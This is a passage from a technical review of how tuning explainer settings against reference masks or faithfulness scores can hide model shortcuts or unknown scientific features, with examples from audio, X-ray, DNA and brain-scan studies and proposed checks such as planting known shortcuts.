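In the sound benchmark, Bolaños and colleagues hoped that faithfulness could replace their time stamps. To measure it, they masked the top-ranked 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of each recording and checked how far the model's score fell. At every percentage, the pattern of results was very different from that for agreement with the time stamps. On the drum recordings, choosing a method by faithfulness would have selected SHAP, which agreed least with the time stamps of the kicks.

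Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, found a similar conflict in artificial time series, where a planted feature separated two classes and was stronger or longer in one of them. Averaged over three explainers and two networks, agreement with the planted feature was higher for that class on seven of eight datasets, but a deletion score favoured the other class on six.

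### When the annotations may be wrong

One defense of faithfulness is that the annotations cause these conflicts, since a classifier may use more than the outlined object. This is convincing for the Routing Game, whose mask-tuned settings concentrate importance on a few patches inside the outline. *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that this can remove evidence the network uses, and the worse deletion score is consistent with that.

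It is less convincing for the drums. When Bolaños and colleagues cut the quiet tails from the masks, the ranking of the methods stayed the same, so the tails don't explain SHAP's last place. The two measures may reward different things. If a recording has three kicks, hiding one makes the answer "three" wrong. An explanation that ranks one kick far above the others can therefore do well in a deletion test, but it needs to rank all three highly to agree well with the annotations. This reasoning fits small deletions better than masking half the recording.

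A good deletion score also doesn't prove that the mask is wrong. An explainer can score well by marking suppressor variables, as in the two-microphone example, or by marking whatever disrupts the model fastest when deleted, even if the disruption comes only from the unfamiliar holes left in the input. Tuning for faithfulness can find the settings that best predict how the model responds to one kind of deletion, but it can't guarantee that the highlighted features are related to the outcome or that the same settings would be best for another kind of deletion.

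### Reporting a range

Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the explainers under every reasonable combination of test settings and averaging the ranks. A user could do the same with candidate settings for one explainer, and keep a patch size only if it ranks well with grey, blurred and noisy replacements alike. This makes it harder to get a desired result by picking one convenient test. It also takes more computing time, 18 times as much in their study, and somebody still has to decide which combinations are reasonable.

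Their average ranks place the gradient worst on ImageNet, although it had the best score in every ImageNet comparison they print. They print only a few of the 18 combinations, so this may be coincidence, but the ranking could also be reversed. Publishing the individual scores alongside the averages would let readers check.

*Playing the Network Backward* reports fuller results for the Routing Game's temperature, which controls how strongly importance concentrates on the network's main paths. The other settings stay at the values tuned for faithfulness.

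| Temperature | Mass accuracy (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.705 | 7.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.665 | 7.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.549 | 6.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.467 | 7.25 |

The table shows that no temperature is best on both measures, and how far each one falls short of the best result. The lowest deletion area is at a temperature between 0.3 and 1.0, the ends of the tested range. If it had been at either end, the obvious next step would have been to try values beyond it.

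Users without masks can report the deletion column and show the heatmaps. They should fix the range of values before looking at any results and give a reason for its limits, such as the size of the smallest object they care about. A finding that holds throughout the range doesn't depend on any one value, though it may fail outside the range. If the finding changes within the range, the report shows where, but users need another reason to prefer one value.

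## Tuned settings in the search for model faults

Agreement with reference masks is a risky reason to prefer a setting in a search for model faults. An auditor wants to know what the model actually uses, and the masks mark only what it should use. If the model relies on something outside the masks, the settings that agree best with them may hide it.

### How tuning can hide a marker

Suppose an X-ray classifier responds to diseased tissue, which is the object it should detect, and to a marker that one hospital stamps on its films:

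$$f = 0.3\,\text{object} + 0.7\,\text{marker}$$

In one film both are present, so both inputs and the output equal 1. Most of that output comes from the marker, and this is the fault the auditor needs to find. For a function this simple, integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the difference between the input and the baseline.

| Baseline (object, marker) | Scores (object, marker) | Mass accuracy, object mask | Output at the baseline |
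|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3, 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Tuning against object masks selects the second baseline. The auditor then sees a heatmap that highlights only diseased tissue, and approves a model that gives a healthy patient a score of 0.7 if the film has a marker.

Completeness holds for both baselines, so checking it does not reveal the problem. The output at the baseline is more informative, because the model still outputs 0.7 with the disease gone, so something else must be driving the output. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) treats low evidence for the class as one condition for a good medical baseline, and the second baseline does not meet it.

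That test takes one run of the model, but it misses some cases. If the classifier needs both features, so that $f = \text{object} \times \text{marker}$, the output at (0, 1) is 0 and the baseline passes. Integrated gradients then gives the object 1 and the marker 0, although removing the marker would reduce the output to 0.

A baseline of (0, 1) is plausible, since it is the same film with the disease removed and the marker left in place. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* favours counterfactual baselines of this general kind, because black, blurred and noisy images don't look like any medical image the model was trained on.

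Plain-colour baselines can also hide features. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for skin-cancer images because dark lesions would get almost no importance. Tuning against outlines of the lesions would help there by steering the user away from black. On an X-ray with a white marker, the same tuning could lead the user to choose white, which would erase the marker from the heatmap.

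Something similar seems to have happened with the watermarked cat and dog photographs. Clark and colleagues repeated their experiment with the pixel scale reversed, so that 0 meant the brightest value. The classifiers performed about as well as before, but integrated gradients now gave the watermarked area less relative importance than the same area of an unmarked photograph, even for the classifier that used the watermark as a shortcut. If the baseline stayed at the usual default of zeros, reversing the scale changed it from black to white. Choosing the baseline that best matched outlines of the animals would probably have meant choosing white.

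### Coughs in happy speech

Tuning against annotations doesn't always hide faults. Bolaños and colleagues, whose sound benchmark compared explainers against time stamps, also used its random forest explainer to look for a fault they had created on purpose. They took recordings of happy, angry, sad and neutral speech and added a cough at a random moment to the happy ones only. A classifier trained on the original recordings detected happy speech with an AUC of 0.761. With the coughs added, the AUC rose to 0.943, because the classifier could now use the cough to identify happy speech.

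The explainer replaced parts of each recording with silence, and its scores located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. In the example that Bolaños and colleagues plot, the scores are highest at the cough. They conclude that these explanations would have alerted a developer who didn't know about the coughs to the problem.

The evidence from the control model is thinner. For the same recording, the classifier trained on clean speech relied mostly on the word "great", and less on "right", "fully approve" and "wonderful". It also gave the cough some importance, perhaps because its training data contained few coughs. Bolaños and colleagues don't report how well the explainer located coughs across all the recordings for this classifier, so some of the 0.92 may reflect how any classifier responds to an unfamiliar noise. Clark and colleagues' results support this possibility, since the classifiers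 trained without any watermarks gave the watermark the most importance.

### Natural shortcuts in AudioSet

A cough inserted into speech may also be easier to find than a sound that naturally accompanies the target. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) therefore looked for shortcuts in AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sound clips. They chose five target sounds and a companion for each, such as laughter for applause. For each pair, they trained one classifier on target clips that contained the companion and another on target clips that didn't.

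To find out which classifiers had learned a shortcut, they tested the ones trained with companions on clips with and without companions. The table gives the average of the recall for the target and the recall for all other sounds, so guessing scores about 0.5.

| Target and companion | Companion present | Companion absent | What the audit reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | laughter |
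| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | speaking |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | nothing about clocks |

The first four classifiers did significantly worse without the companion, so they had learned the shortcut. The dog classifier had not.

The audit used the random forest explainer from the earlier benchmark. It kept roughly the highest-scoring tenth of each clip and silenced the rest. Six audio-language models then described the remaining audio, and a language model condensed the descriptions of 30 clips into a few recurring concepts. A concept counted only if at least three of the six models supported it. This procedure clearly identified three of the four shortcuts. It described the fourth as a "continuous sound", and an auditor would have had to listen to the clips to discover that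 it was wind.

Bolaños and colleagues point out that none of the companion sounds appeared among the concepts for the clean classifiers. That is weak evidence, because the clips they explained for those classifiers didn't contain the companion sounds. The dog classifier is a better control, though only one case, because its clips did contain clocks and it didn't rely on them. The audit's findings for that classifier didn't include clocks.

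The audit also reported "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion" for the clean applause classifier. Bolaños and colleagues attribute "explosion" to a mistaken description of dense clapping. Crowd noise might be a real shortcut that nobody planted, since 21 of the 30 clips had crowd labels. To find out, someone would have to test the classifier on applause without a crowd.

### Why the choice of tuning model matters

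Bolaños and colleagues chose the random forest on their benchmark, where ignoring coughs didn't improve an explainer's score, and then applied it unchanged to the emotion classifier. The researchers in the AudioSet study also fixed the type of explainer, but they tried six cut-offs with both silence and noise and don't say how they chose one of the twelve combinations. If they chose the one that identified the most shortcuts, its success rate is probably too high.

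The X-ray example shows why it helps to tune on a sound model. Suppose the sound model is $f = \text{object}$, which gives the marker no weight. Integrated gradients then gives (1, 0) with either baseline, so both have a mass accuracy of 1.0, and the search no longer favors the baseline that hides markers.

The tuning also does nothing to rule out that baseline, and could select it by chance. The danger is greater with real explainers because they often highlight eye-catching details that a model barely uses. If the tuning images contain bright markers, hiding them can improve agreement even when the model is sound. Tuning on a sound model therefore reduces the danger but does not remove it.

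The user also needs evidence that the tuning model is sound. High accuracy on ordinary test data is not enough, because the shortcut usually works there too. A test like the one for AudioSet is better because it compares performance with and without the suspected feature and doesn't depend on any explainer.

### Training the model to match the masks

Instead of changing the explainer to agree with the masks, a developer can change the model. Explanation-guided learning adds a second term to the training loss:

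$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}}$$

The first term penalises wrong labels. In the usual version, the second penalises explanations that disagree with the mask, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term. Unlike tuning an explainer, training with this loss could remove the fault from the model.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested how often it does. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and trained classifiers to name the item. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a colour cast over the whole image. It matched the label in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of training images. To measure how much the classifiers relied on the shortcut, they also tested them on images where they had assigned it at random.

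Two methods trained the classifier's gradient map to fall on the clothing. They raised mass accuracy by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on the images with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. A third method used the same masks to make extra training images that showed only the clothing. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in mass accuracy. All these accuracy gains may be slightly overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues report results for the value of $\lambda$ that did best on the same test.

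Showing the classifier images without the shortcut forces it to learn from the clothing. Training its gradient map lets it reduce the loss by producing a better-looking map while still using the shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The extra images helped less with the colour cast, which also covers the clothing and so remains after the masking.

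Agreement improved most clearly for gradient-based explainers and more weakly for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. This is expected, because the training had used gradient maps. An auditor who receives a model trained this way should also use an explainer that is not gradient-based.

Faithfulness scores didn't show whether a classifier had improved. When the background matched the label 95 per cent of the time, training on clothing alone made the ResNet-18 classifier more reliant on the clothing and more accurate when the background shortcut was absent. Yet the faithfulness score fell for all six explainers. A faithful explanation of a faulty model should highlight the fault, so a high faithfulness score doesn't show whether the model is sound.

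The study by Akter and colleagues raises a related concern. Training their brain-tumour classifier for consistent heatmaps brought the heatmaps closer to the tumour masks, which the researchers used only for scoring, but the insertion and deletion results were mixed. Both versions of the classifier scored 0.57 on another faithfulness measure, which removes whole superpixels.

An earlier study had shown that the type of tumour in this collection can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour, so the classifier may have had a shortcut available. For pituitary tumours, the original classifier was about 95 per cent accurate, but its heatmap peaked inside the tumour in only 7 per cent of scans. This poor agreement might have been a correct warning that the classifier relied on such a shortcut. A developer who tuned the heatmap settings to raise the agreement score, without checking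 what the classifier relied on, could have removed the warning without fixing the fault.

Tuning an explainer gives even less reason for confidence than retraining the model. Retraining might have changed what the model relies on, but tuning leaves the model unchanged, so better agreement can't mean that the model has improved.

### Planting a known shortcut

An auditor can test tuned settings on a fault whose location is known. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) sets out a procedure for text, and *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar one for images. The check described below combines this approach with the control that Clark and colleagues used.

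1. Freeze the tuned settings.
2. Add a marker to the training examples of one class, and train a model with the same design as the one under audit.
3. Train a control model on data where the marker is equally common in every class.
4. Confirm that the first model relies on the marker and the control doesn't. Take unmarked examples that each model assigns to other classes, add the marker, and count how many switch to the marked class. Adebayo and colleagues required more than 85 per cent for a faulty model and less than 10 per cent for a sound one.
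5. Explain marked examples for both models, with the tuned settings and with the defaults.
6. Reject the tuned settings if they don't give the marker clearly more importance in the faulty model than in the control, or if they find it less often than the defaults do.

In the X-ray example, the baseline of (0, 1) fails because it gives the marker a score of 0 in both models.

Bastings and colleagues found that such a check can separate good baselines from bad ones. They added invented words to film reviews as shortcuts that determined the label, then trained BERT, a transformer, on a mixture of ordinary and altered reviews. In the simplest version, a single word determined the label. In the others, a word did so only if a second word was present, or the label depended on the order of two words. The table shows the share of top-ranked words that belonged to the shortcut when integrated gradients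 explained the class score.

| Baseline | Single word | Word plus context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Padding symbol | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Mask symbol | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference, so approximation error doesn't explain these gaps. The mask symbol looks nearly perfect on the single word but misses over a third of the words in the other two versions. An auditor should therefore plant shortcuts of several kinds, including ones that involve two features.

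The planted model should also have the same design as the audited one. Ranking words by the length of their gradient vectors put the shortcut words first at least 87 per cent of the time in BERT. In an LSTM, the same method's precision was only about 50 per cent for most two-word shortcuts.

The control matters because explainers also produce false positives. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM to compare each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the planted tag. For hand X-rays, integrated gradients scored 0.67 with the faulty model and 0.46 with the sound one. For dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.71 with the faulty model and 0.76 with the sound one, so its heatmaps matched the ideal slightly better when the model ignored the tag. Both methods would have passed a check that used only the faulty models.

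*Hide and Seek* (2026) plants the shortcut at four rates instead of comparing only two models. As the rate rises, the classifier's accuracy on clean images falls, and the importance given to real image content should fall with it. This tests whether an explainer's output reflects how heavily the classifier relies on the shortcut, which an auditor often needs to know. But with only four rates, even a correlation of 0.9 could easily arise by chance.

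### Faults nobody thought to plant

Passing the check shows that an explainer with these settings can find one kind of shortcut, but it gives little assurance about others. The explainers that Adebayo and colleagues tested could find a tag or a striped pattern but struggled with a blurred background. They also showed little sign of a shortcut when the examples being explained didn't contain it. An auditor who looks only at unmarked films may never see a sign that the model relies on the marker, whichever settings the explainer uses.

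People can miss a fault even when the heatmap shows it. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts didn't conclusively reject the faulty classifiers, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Warned participants who used SmoothGrad gave the faulty classifiers a median rating of 3 out of 5. The only warned participants who rejected them used a method that tests for named concepts.

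*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut, and argues that some explainers may detect shortcuts the user doesn't know about. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) looks for patterns across a whole dataset. It divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings from three models. Both approaches work without anyone outlining the shortcut, but they need suitable models for comparison.

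### When tuning is acceptable in an audit

Tuning question-defining settings against masks is reasonable under the following conditions.

1. The tuning uses other models, and tests without the suspected shortcuts suggest that those models are sound.
2. The auditor freezes the settings, including any threshold, before looking at the model under audit.
3. The settings pass the planting check for several kinds of shortcut.
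4. The report shows the default heatmap beside the tuned one and, for methods with a baseline, gives the model's output there.

If a region scores highly in only one of the two heatmaps, the auditor should alter that region and see whether the prediction changes. The auditor shouldn't present the tuned explainer's agreement with the masks as evidence that the model is sound, because that agreement was the reason for choosing its settings.

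An auditor with no sound model to tune on can tune against planted shortcuts. The reference mask then covers the marker, which the model does use. This reverses the choice of baseline in the X-ray example, because (0, 0) has a mass accuracy of 0.7 against the marker and (0, 1) has 0. The auditor should reserve some kinds of shortcut for the final check, since settings that work for a bright tag in one corner may miss a faint tint across the whole image.

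## Tuned settings in scientific discovery

Scientists who use a model for discovery want to learn about nature, not about the model. They train it on natural data, check that it predicts well on new data, and then use its explanations to identify features that may matter in nature. For example, if a network predicts where a certain protein attaches to the genome and a short DNA sequence repeatedly scores highly in its explanations, scientists can test in the laboratory whether that sequence affects where the protein attaches.

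Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, estimated how common this is. They found 1,151 articles that combine explainable AI with science, used a language model to narrow them to 111 based on their abstracts, and checked those by hand. Of the 1,151 articles, 56 (4.9 per cent) used explanations to propose new scientific hypotheses, and 39 of those (70 per cent) used SHAP.

Rawal and colleagues call 4.9 per cent a lower bound, because the language model they used as a filter may have rejected relevant articles. They say the figure could be as high as 49 per cent if the model misclassified rejected articles as often as the ones it kept. About half of the articles it kept were irrelevant, but that is no reason to think that half of those it rejected were relevant. The share for SHAP is probably too high, because "SHAP" was one of their search terms and they didn't search for any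 other explainer by name.

### An unknown feature counts as an error

*AI4X Roadmap* (2025) distinguishes using explanations to confirm existing knowledge from using them to discover new knowledge. Reference masks suit confirmation, because experts can mark only what they already know. A real feature that nobody knows about lies outside the mask, so agreement measures count highlighting it as a mistake.

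Suppose a model relies on feature A, which biologists know about, and feature B, which they don't, and both are related to the outcome in nature. An accurate explainer gives A a score of 0.6 and B a score of 0.4. The mask contains only A, and the setting to tune is $k$, the number of top features that the explainer keeps:

$$\mathrm{Mass}(k=2) = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4} = 0.6, \qquad \mathrm{Mass}(k=1) = \frac{0.6}{0.6} = 1.0$$

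Tuning selects $k=1$, which removes the discovery. Separate test examples don't reveal the problem, because their masks also leave out B. The SHAP library's limit of ten features is such a setting, and a threshold on the heatmap can have the same effect.

Tuning on AUC does less harm here than tuning on mass accuracy. If the input has ten features and A ranks above B, the AUC is 1.0 whether the user keeps one feature or two. On inputs where B ranks above A, the AUC is 0.89 if the user keeps both and 0.44 if the user keeps only the top one, so any such inputs would make the search favour keeping both.

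A more direct remedy is to score only features known to be relevant or irrelevant. Suppose the researcher added a third feature, C, that is random noise, and the explainer wrongly gives it an attribution of 0.1.

| Features kept | Mass accuracy, B counted as an error | Mass accuracy, B left out of the score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| A and B | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the score leaves out B, dropping C improves the score but dropping B does not. The last two rows tie, so the user should break ties by keeping more features. Bolaños and colleagues do something similar on a small scale when they ignore sound segments that only partly overlap an annotated event.

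This remedy requires features known to be irrelevant, which are hard to find outside artificial data. Rawal and colleagues made one by transforming a diabetes dataset so that age was uncorrelated with the disease. SHAP and LIME still assigned age some importance. That would mislead someone studying diabetes, even if the model's output depended on age. A score that penalised any importance assigned to age would have exposed the problem.

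### Calibrating on known features

A defender of tuning can reply that people calibrate instruments on known cases before using them on unknown ones. A technician checks a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, then uses it on a liquid of unknown temperature. Similarly, if certain settings recover twenty known features, a scientist has some reason to trust them to find an unknown one.

This argument holds as long as the unknown case resembles the known ones. The thermometer works because it responds to temperature the same way in every liquid. Explainer settings carry over only if new features are similar to known ones in size, strength and form.

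Settings tuned on a known feature can hide a smaller one. Suppose a user smooths a heatmap of DNA by averaging the scores of neighbouring letters, and tuning on a 19-letter feature leads to a 19-letter window. The known feature keeps its full height at the centre. A new 6-letter feature with the same score per letter peaks at 6/19, or 0.32, of that height, so a threshold could easily remove it.

Feature strength is a problem because researchers probably find the strongest features first, leaving weaker ones to discover. Annotating only clear cases can make this worse. In a study of barley grains, Tětková and colleagues had one annotator mark 173 images for a fungal infection and 145 for damaged husks, using only images where it was obvious what to mark. But the infection can tint a whole grain pink, and experts often judge a grain by its overall appearance. A method tuned on the clear cases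 might miss a faint or widespread sign.

Features can also differ in form. Some have sharp edges, some are diffuse, and some matter only in combination. Someone who tunes occlusion on features that act independently may choose a patch too small to detect two features that can substitute for each other.

### Brain scans

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) tested in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* whether explainers that work on photographs also work on brain scans. They used scans of about 45,000 people and designed tasks in which they knew where the signal was.

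Predicting the raw size of a brain region isn't a suitable task, because it is correlated with the sizes of other regions. A model could estimate the size of the hippocampus from the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, and an accurate explanation would highlight the ventricles. Siegel and colleagues therefore used other anatomical measurements to estimate the part of each measurement that reflects the brain as a whole, subtracted it, and trained models to predict the remainder. When they removed the target region from the scans, the models could no longer predict the remainder, which confirmed that the signal came from that region.

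They also made two artificial diseases, each defined by measurements from separate regions. In addition, they trained a model to predict the amount of damage to the brain's white matter and used outlines of each person's lesions as masks.

SmoothGrad was consistently accurate across these tasks. Grad-CAM often missed the right region, and layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted regions unrelated to the task. But on ImageNet photographs, both methods scored higher than SmoothGrad. Someone who chose an explainer by its agreement with masks on photographs would therefore have chosen badly for brain scans.

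Users of layer-wise relevance propagation must choose a rule for passing importance back through each layer. Siegel and colleagues say that researchers have often chosen these rules for visual appeal and for how well they locate objects in photographs. The standard combinations of rules failed on brain scans, but multiplying the gradient by the input, which is equivalent to the method's most basic rule, performed well.

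This looks like a case of tuned settings failing on a new kind of feature. Siegel and colleagues suspect that some of the rules shift importance towards high-contrast boundaries, or discard evidence that lowers the output, but they have not tested these explanations separately. They chose the settings for their comparison based on common practice or preliminary evaluations, so they did not measure how well settings found by a formal search would transfer.

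The choice of explainer also affected what a scientist would conclude about a disease. Siegel and colleagues trained a model to estimate age from brain scans and compared its explanations for people with and without multiple sclerosis. Layer-wise relevance propagation and Excitation Backprop indicated that the model relied more on the ventricles in people with the disease, whereas SmoothGrad and DeepLIFT indicated that it relied on them less. SmoothGrad's record on the other tasks is a reason to prefer its result, but there is no ground-truth mask to check it against.

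Sometimes earlier research can supply a mask. Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, compared heatmaps from an Alzheimer's classifier with a map that combined 77 studies and 773 affected locations. They used the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two areas divided by the sum of their sizes:

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|S \cap G|}{|S| + |G|}$$

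where $S$ is the highlighted area and $G$ is the mask. Integrated gradients scored 0.55, guided Grad-CAM 0.54 and layer-wise relevance propagation 0.50.

If the highlighted area and the mask were the same size, a Dice score of 0.55 would mean that 45 per cent of the highlighted area lay outside the mask. Some of that outside area might be affected tissue that earlier studies missed, and some might be noise. The Dice score treats both as errors, so tuning the settings to raise the score could remove either.

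### Regulatory DNA

Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and help switch genes on or off. Each tends to bind to a characteristic pattern of letters, called a motif. Known motifs make convenient masks because databases record where they occur.

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, tested five explainers on three DNA models, using over 88,000 sequences with known motif positions. For each explanation, they found the motif-length stretch of DNA with the highest total importance and measured how much of it overlapped the motif. They describe the results for one model in most detail. For that model, every explainer had a median overlap above 0.5 for the protein CTCF. The medians were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 for MAX and GATA1, and close to zero for SP1 and TBP.

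Raw overlaps are hard to compare because a longer motif is easier to hit by chance. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, a preprint without peer review, give the expected overlap for a randomly placed stretch:

$$\pi_0 = \frac{L}{N - L + 1}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the motif and $N$ is the length of the sequence. In a 512-letter sequence, the chance overlap is 0.038 for CTCF's 19-letter motif and 0.020 for MAX's 10-letter one. It is higher in practice because the motifs tend to sit near the middle of the sequences, so Han and Kim also estimated a chance level $\pi$ from the motifs' actual positions. They corrected the overlap $s$ with

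$$\frac{s - \pi}{1 - \pi}$$

which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. They trained their own models on the same five proteins and explained them with integrated gradients. The table also shows the models' average output for real binding sequences and for random strings of letters.

| Protein | Overlap | Corrected overlap | Output, real sequences | Output, random sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
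| CTCF | 0.586 | 0.555 | 0.797 | 0.303 |
| GATA1 | 0.502 | 0.479 | 0.950 | 0.718 |
| MAX | 0.339 | 0.314 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| TBP | 0.013 | −0.042 | 0.745 | 0.983 |
| SP1 | 0.009 | −0.041 | 0.917 | 0.946 |

Integrated gradients recovered the motifs of CTCF, GATA1 and MAX but missed those of SP1 and TBP. A scientist who had tested it only on the first three would have had no warning of the misses.

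Han and Kim argue that the models are at fault, not the explainer. The models for SP1 and TBP score random sequences higher than real binding sequences, so a high score evidently doesn't require the motif. If the scores depend on something spread through the whole sequence, such as the mix of letters, there may be no motif for the explainer to find.

The MAX result complicates this argument. Its model also scores random sequences almost as highly as real ones, yet integrated gradients partly recovered the motif. Another of Han and Kim's tests fits better. They compared each model with a simple classifier that only counts short strings of letters. The full model's AUC was higher by about 0.09 for SP1 and TBP, 0.20 for MAX and 0.32 for CTCF.

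Tuning an explainer doesn't change the model, so settings that highlighted the SP1 motif might make the heatmap look right even if the model doesn't use the motif. The user should first check that the model uses the known features. Neither paper was meant to test tuning, and the set-up section of each lists the explainers without giving their settings, such as the baseline for integrated gradients.

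Replacing motif masks with a deletion test wouldn't necessarily help. Han and Kim replaced letters with N, the symbol for an unknown letter, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The CTCF model's output started at 0.68, rose to 0.77 after 128 replacements and ended at 0.60 when every letter had been replaced. Since the model classifies a sequence of only Ns as a probable binding site, the area under this curve is a poor guide for choosing settings.

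### Animal sounds

Research on animal calls illustrates how masks can penalise a real signal. *GetNetUPAM* (2025) compares networks that detect blue whale D-calls. Only one of the five heatmaps shown for an existing network closely followed the outline of the call. One of the new networks also responded to A-calls, another type of blue whale call, which the paper reasonably treats as a weakness in a D-call detector. If nobody had yet described A-calls, however, scoring against D-call masks would have penalised the network for detecting them.

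Experts may not know which parts of a call to mark. *An Expert-in-the-Loop Toolbox for Explainable AI in Animal Communication* studies models that recognise individual capuchin monkeys by their voices. It scores heatmaps against expert annotations on ranking, overlap and similarity of distribution. Its annotation software plays the marked and unmarked parts of a recording separately, so experts can listen for anything they failed to mark. This helps with sounds that people can hear and recognise as relevant, but perhaps not with differences that only the model or the monkeys can detect.

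Some known features are also too easy to match to be a good test of an explainer. In *Decoding Insect Song* (2026), integrated gradients highlighted the main frequency band and the loudest parts of insect calls. The paper takes this as a sign that the model recognises the songs by their distinguishing parts. But a map of loudness would highlight much the same areas without any model, so the match is little evidence of whether the explainer could find a quiet feature that nobody has described.

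### Withholding a known type of feature

Researchers could test the calibration argument by treating a known type of feature as if it were unknown.

1. Choose several known feature types, such as the motifs of ten proteins, and confirm by altering the input that the model uses them.
2. Remove one type from the masks, but leave it in the sequences.
3. Tune the explainer against the remaining types.
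4. On new examples, compare how well the tuned and default settings recover the withheld type, corrected for chance.
5. Repeat the procedure with each type withheld in turn.

The withheld type must stay in the tuning sequences, unmarked, because real unknown features are also present but unmarked. Removing every sequence that contains it would test whether the settings carry over, but not whether tuning suppresses features outside the mask. If two proteins bind to nearly the same motif, researchers should withhold both, because otherwise the "unknown" feature would be almost identical to a known one.

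In the example with features A and B, withholding B would reveal the problem immediately, because the default setting, which keeps both features, gives B a score of 0.4, while the tuned setting gives it 0.

None of the DNA, brain or sound studies described here ran this test. Siegel and colleagues came closest. They evaluated the same explainers on single regions, pairs of regions and scattered lesions, but they didn't tune on one kind of target and withhold another. One reason to expect tuned settings to fail on a new kind of target is that the best fill value differed between drums and dogs in the sound benchmark by Bolaños and colleagues, although the classifiers differed too.

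Passing the test would support using the tuned settings, especially for new features like the withheld ones. It would not be conclusive, because people have already found every withheld type, and the features still unknown may be harder to detect.

### Checking a candidate feature

A scientist can reduce the risk of losing a discovery by keeping a separate list of high-scoring features that match nothing known. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) labels each motif its network finds with the most similar known motif, or leaves it unlabelled if none is similar enough. An unlabelled motif is probably a mistake in a simulation that contains only known motifs, but in human DNA it could also be a discovery.

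Before following up an unlabelled feature, the scientist should repeat the run to check that the feature isn't random error. *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal* (2025) reports that repeated LIME runs on the same spectrogram highlighted different regions, some of them empty.

The next step is to test how the model responds to changes in the sequence. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) describes three kinds of test for DNA. Removing a feature shows whether the prediction depends on it, inserting it into random sequences shows whether it is enough on its own, and moving it shows whether its position matters. The insertion test works only if the model gives random sequences low scores. Han and Kim's TBP model gives them a score of 0.983, so adding a motif could hardly raise the output.

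These tests show which features the model uses, but only evidence from nature can show that a feature matters in nature. Such evidence is rare. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to extract information from 3,575 genomics papers on interpretable machine learning. They found that 86 per cent used a single interpretation method, nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate the results, and only 2.81 per cent, about 100 papers, included laboratory experiments. The DNA and brain studies above compare explanations with existing knowledge, so none of them confirms a new feature by experiment.

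Zhou and colleagues recommend choosing which features to test in the laboratory at random from the whole range of importance scores, fixing the list before the experiments begin and reporting the failures. A scientist who has tuned the settings should also test features that score highly only under the default settings. If experiments confirm these about as often as features that score highly under both, the tuning is making the scientist miss real discoveries.
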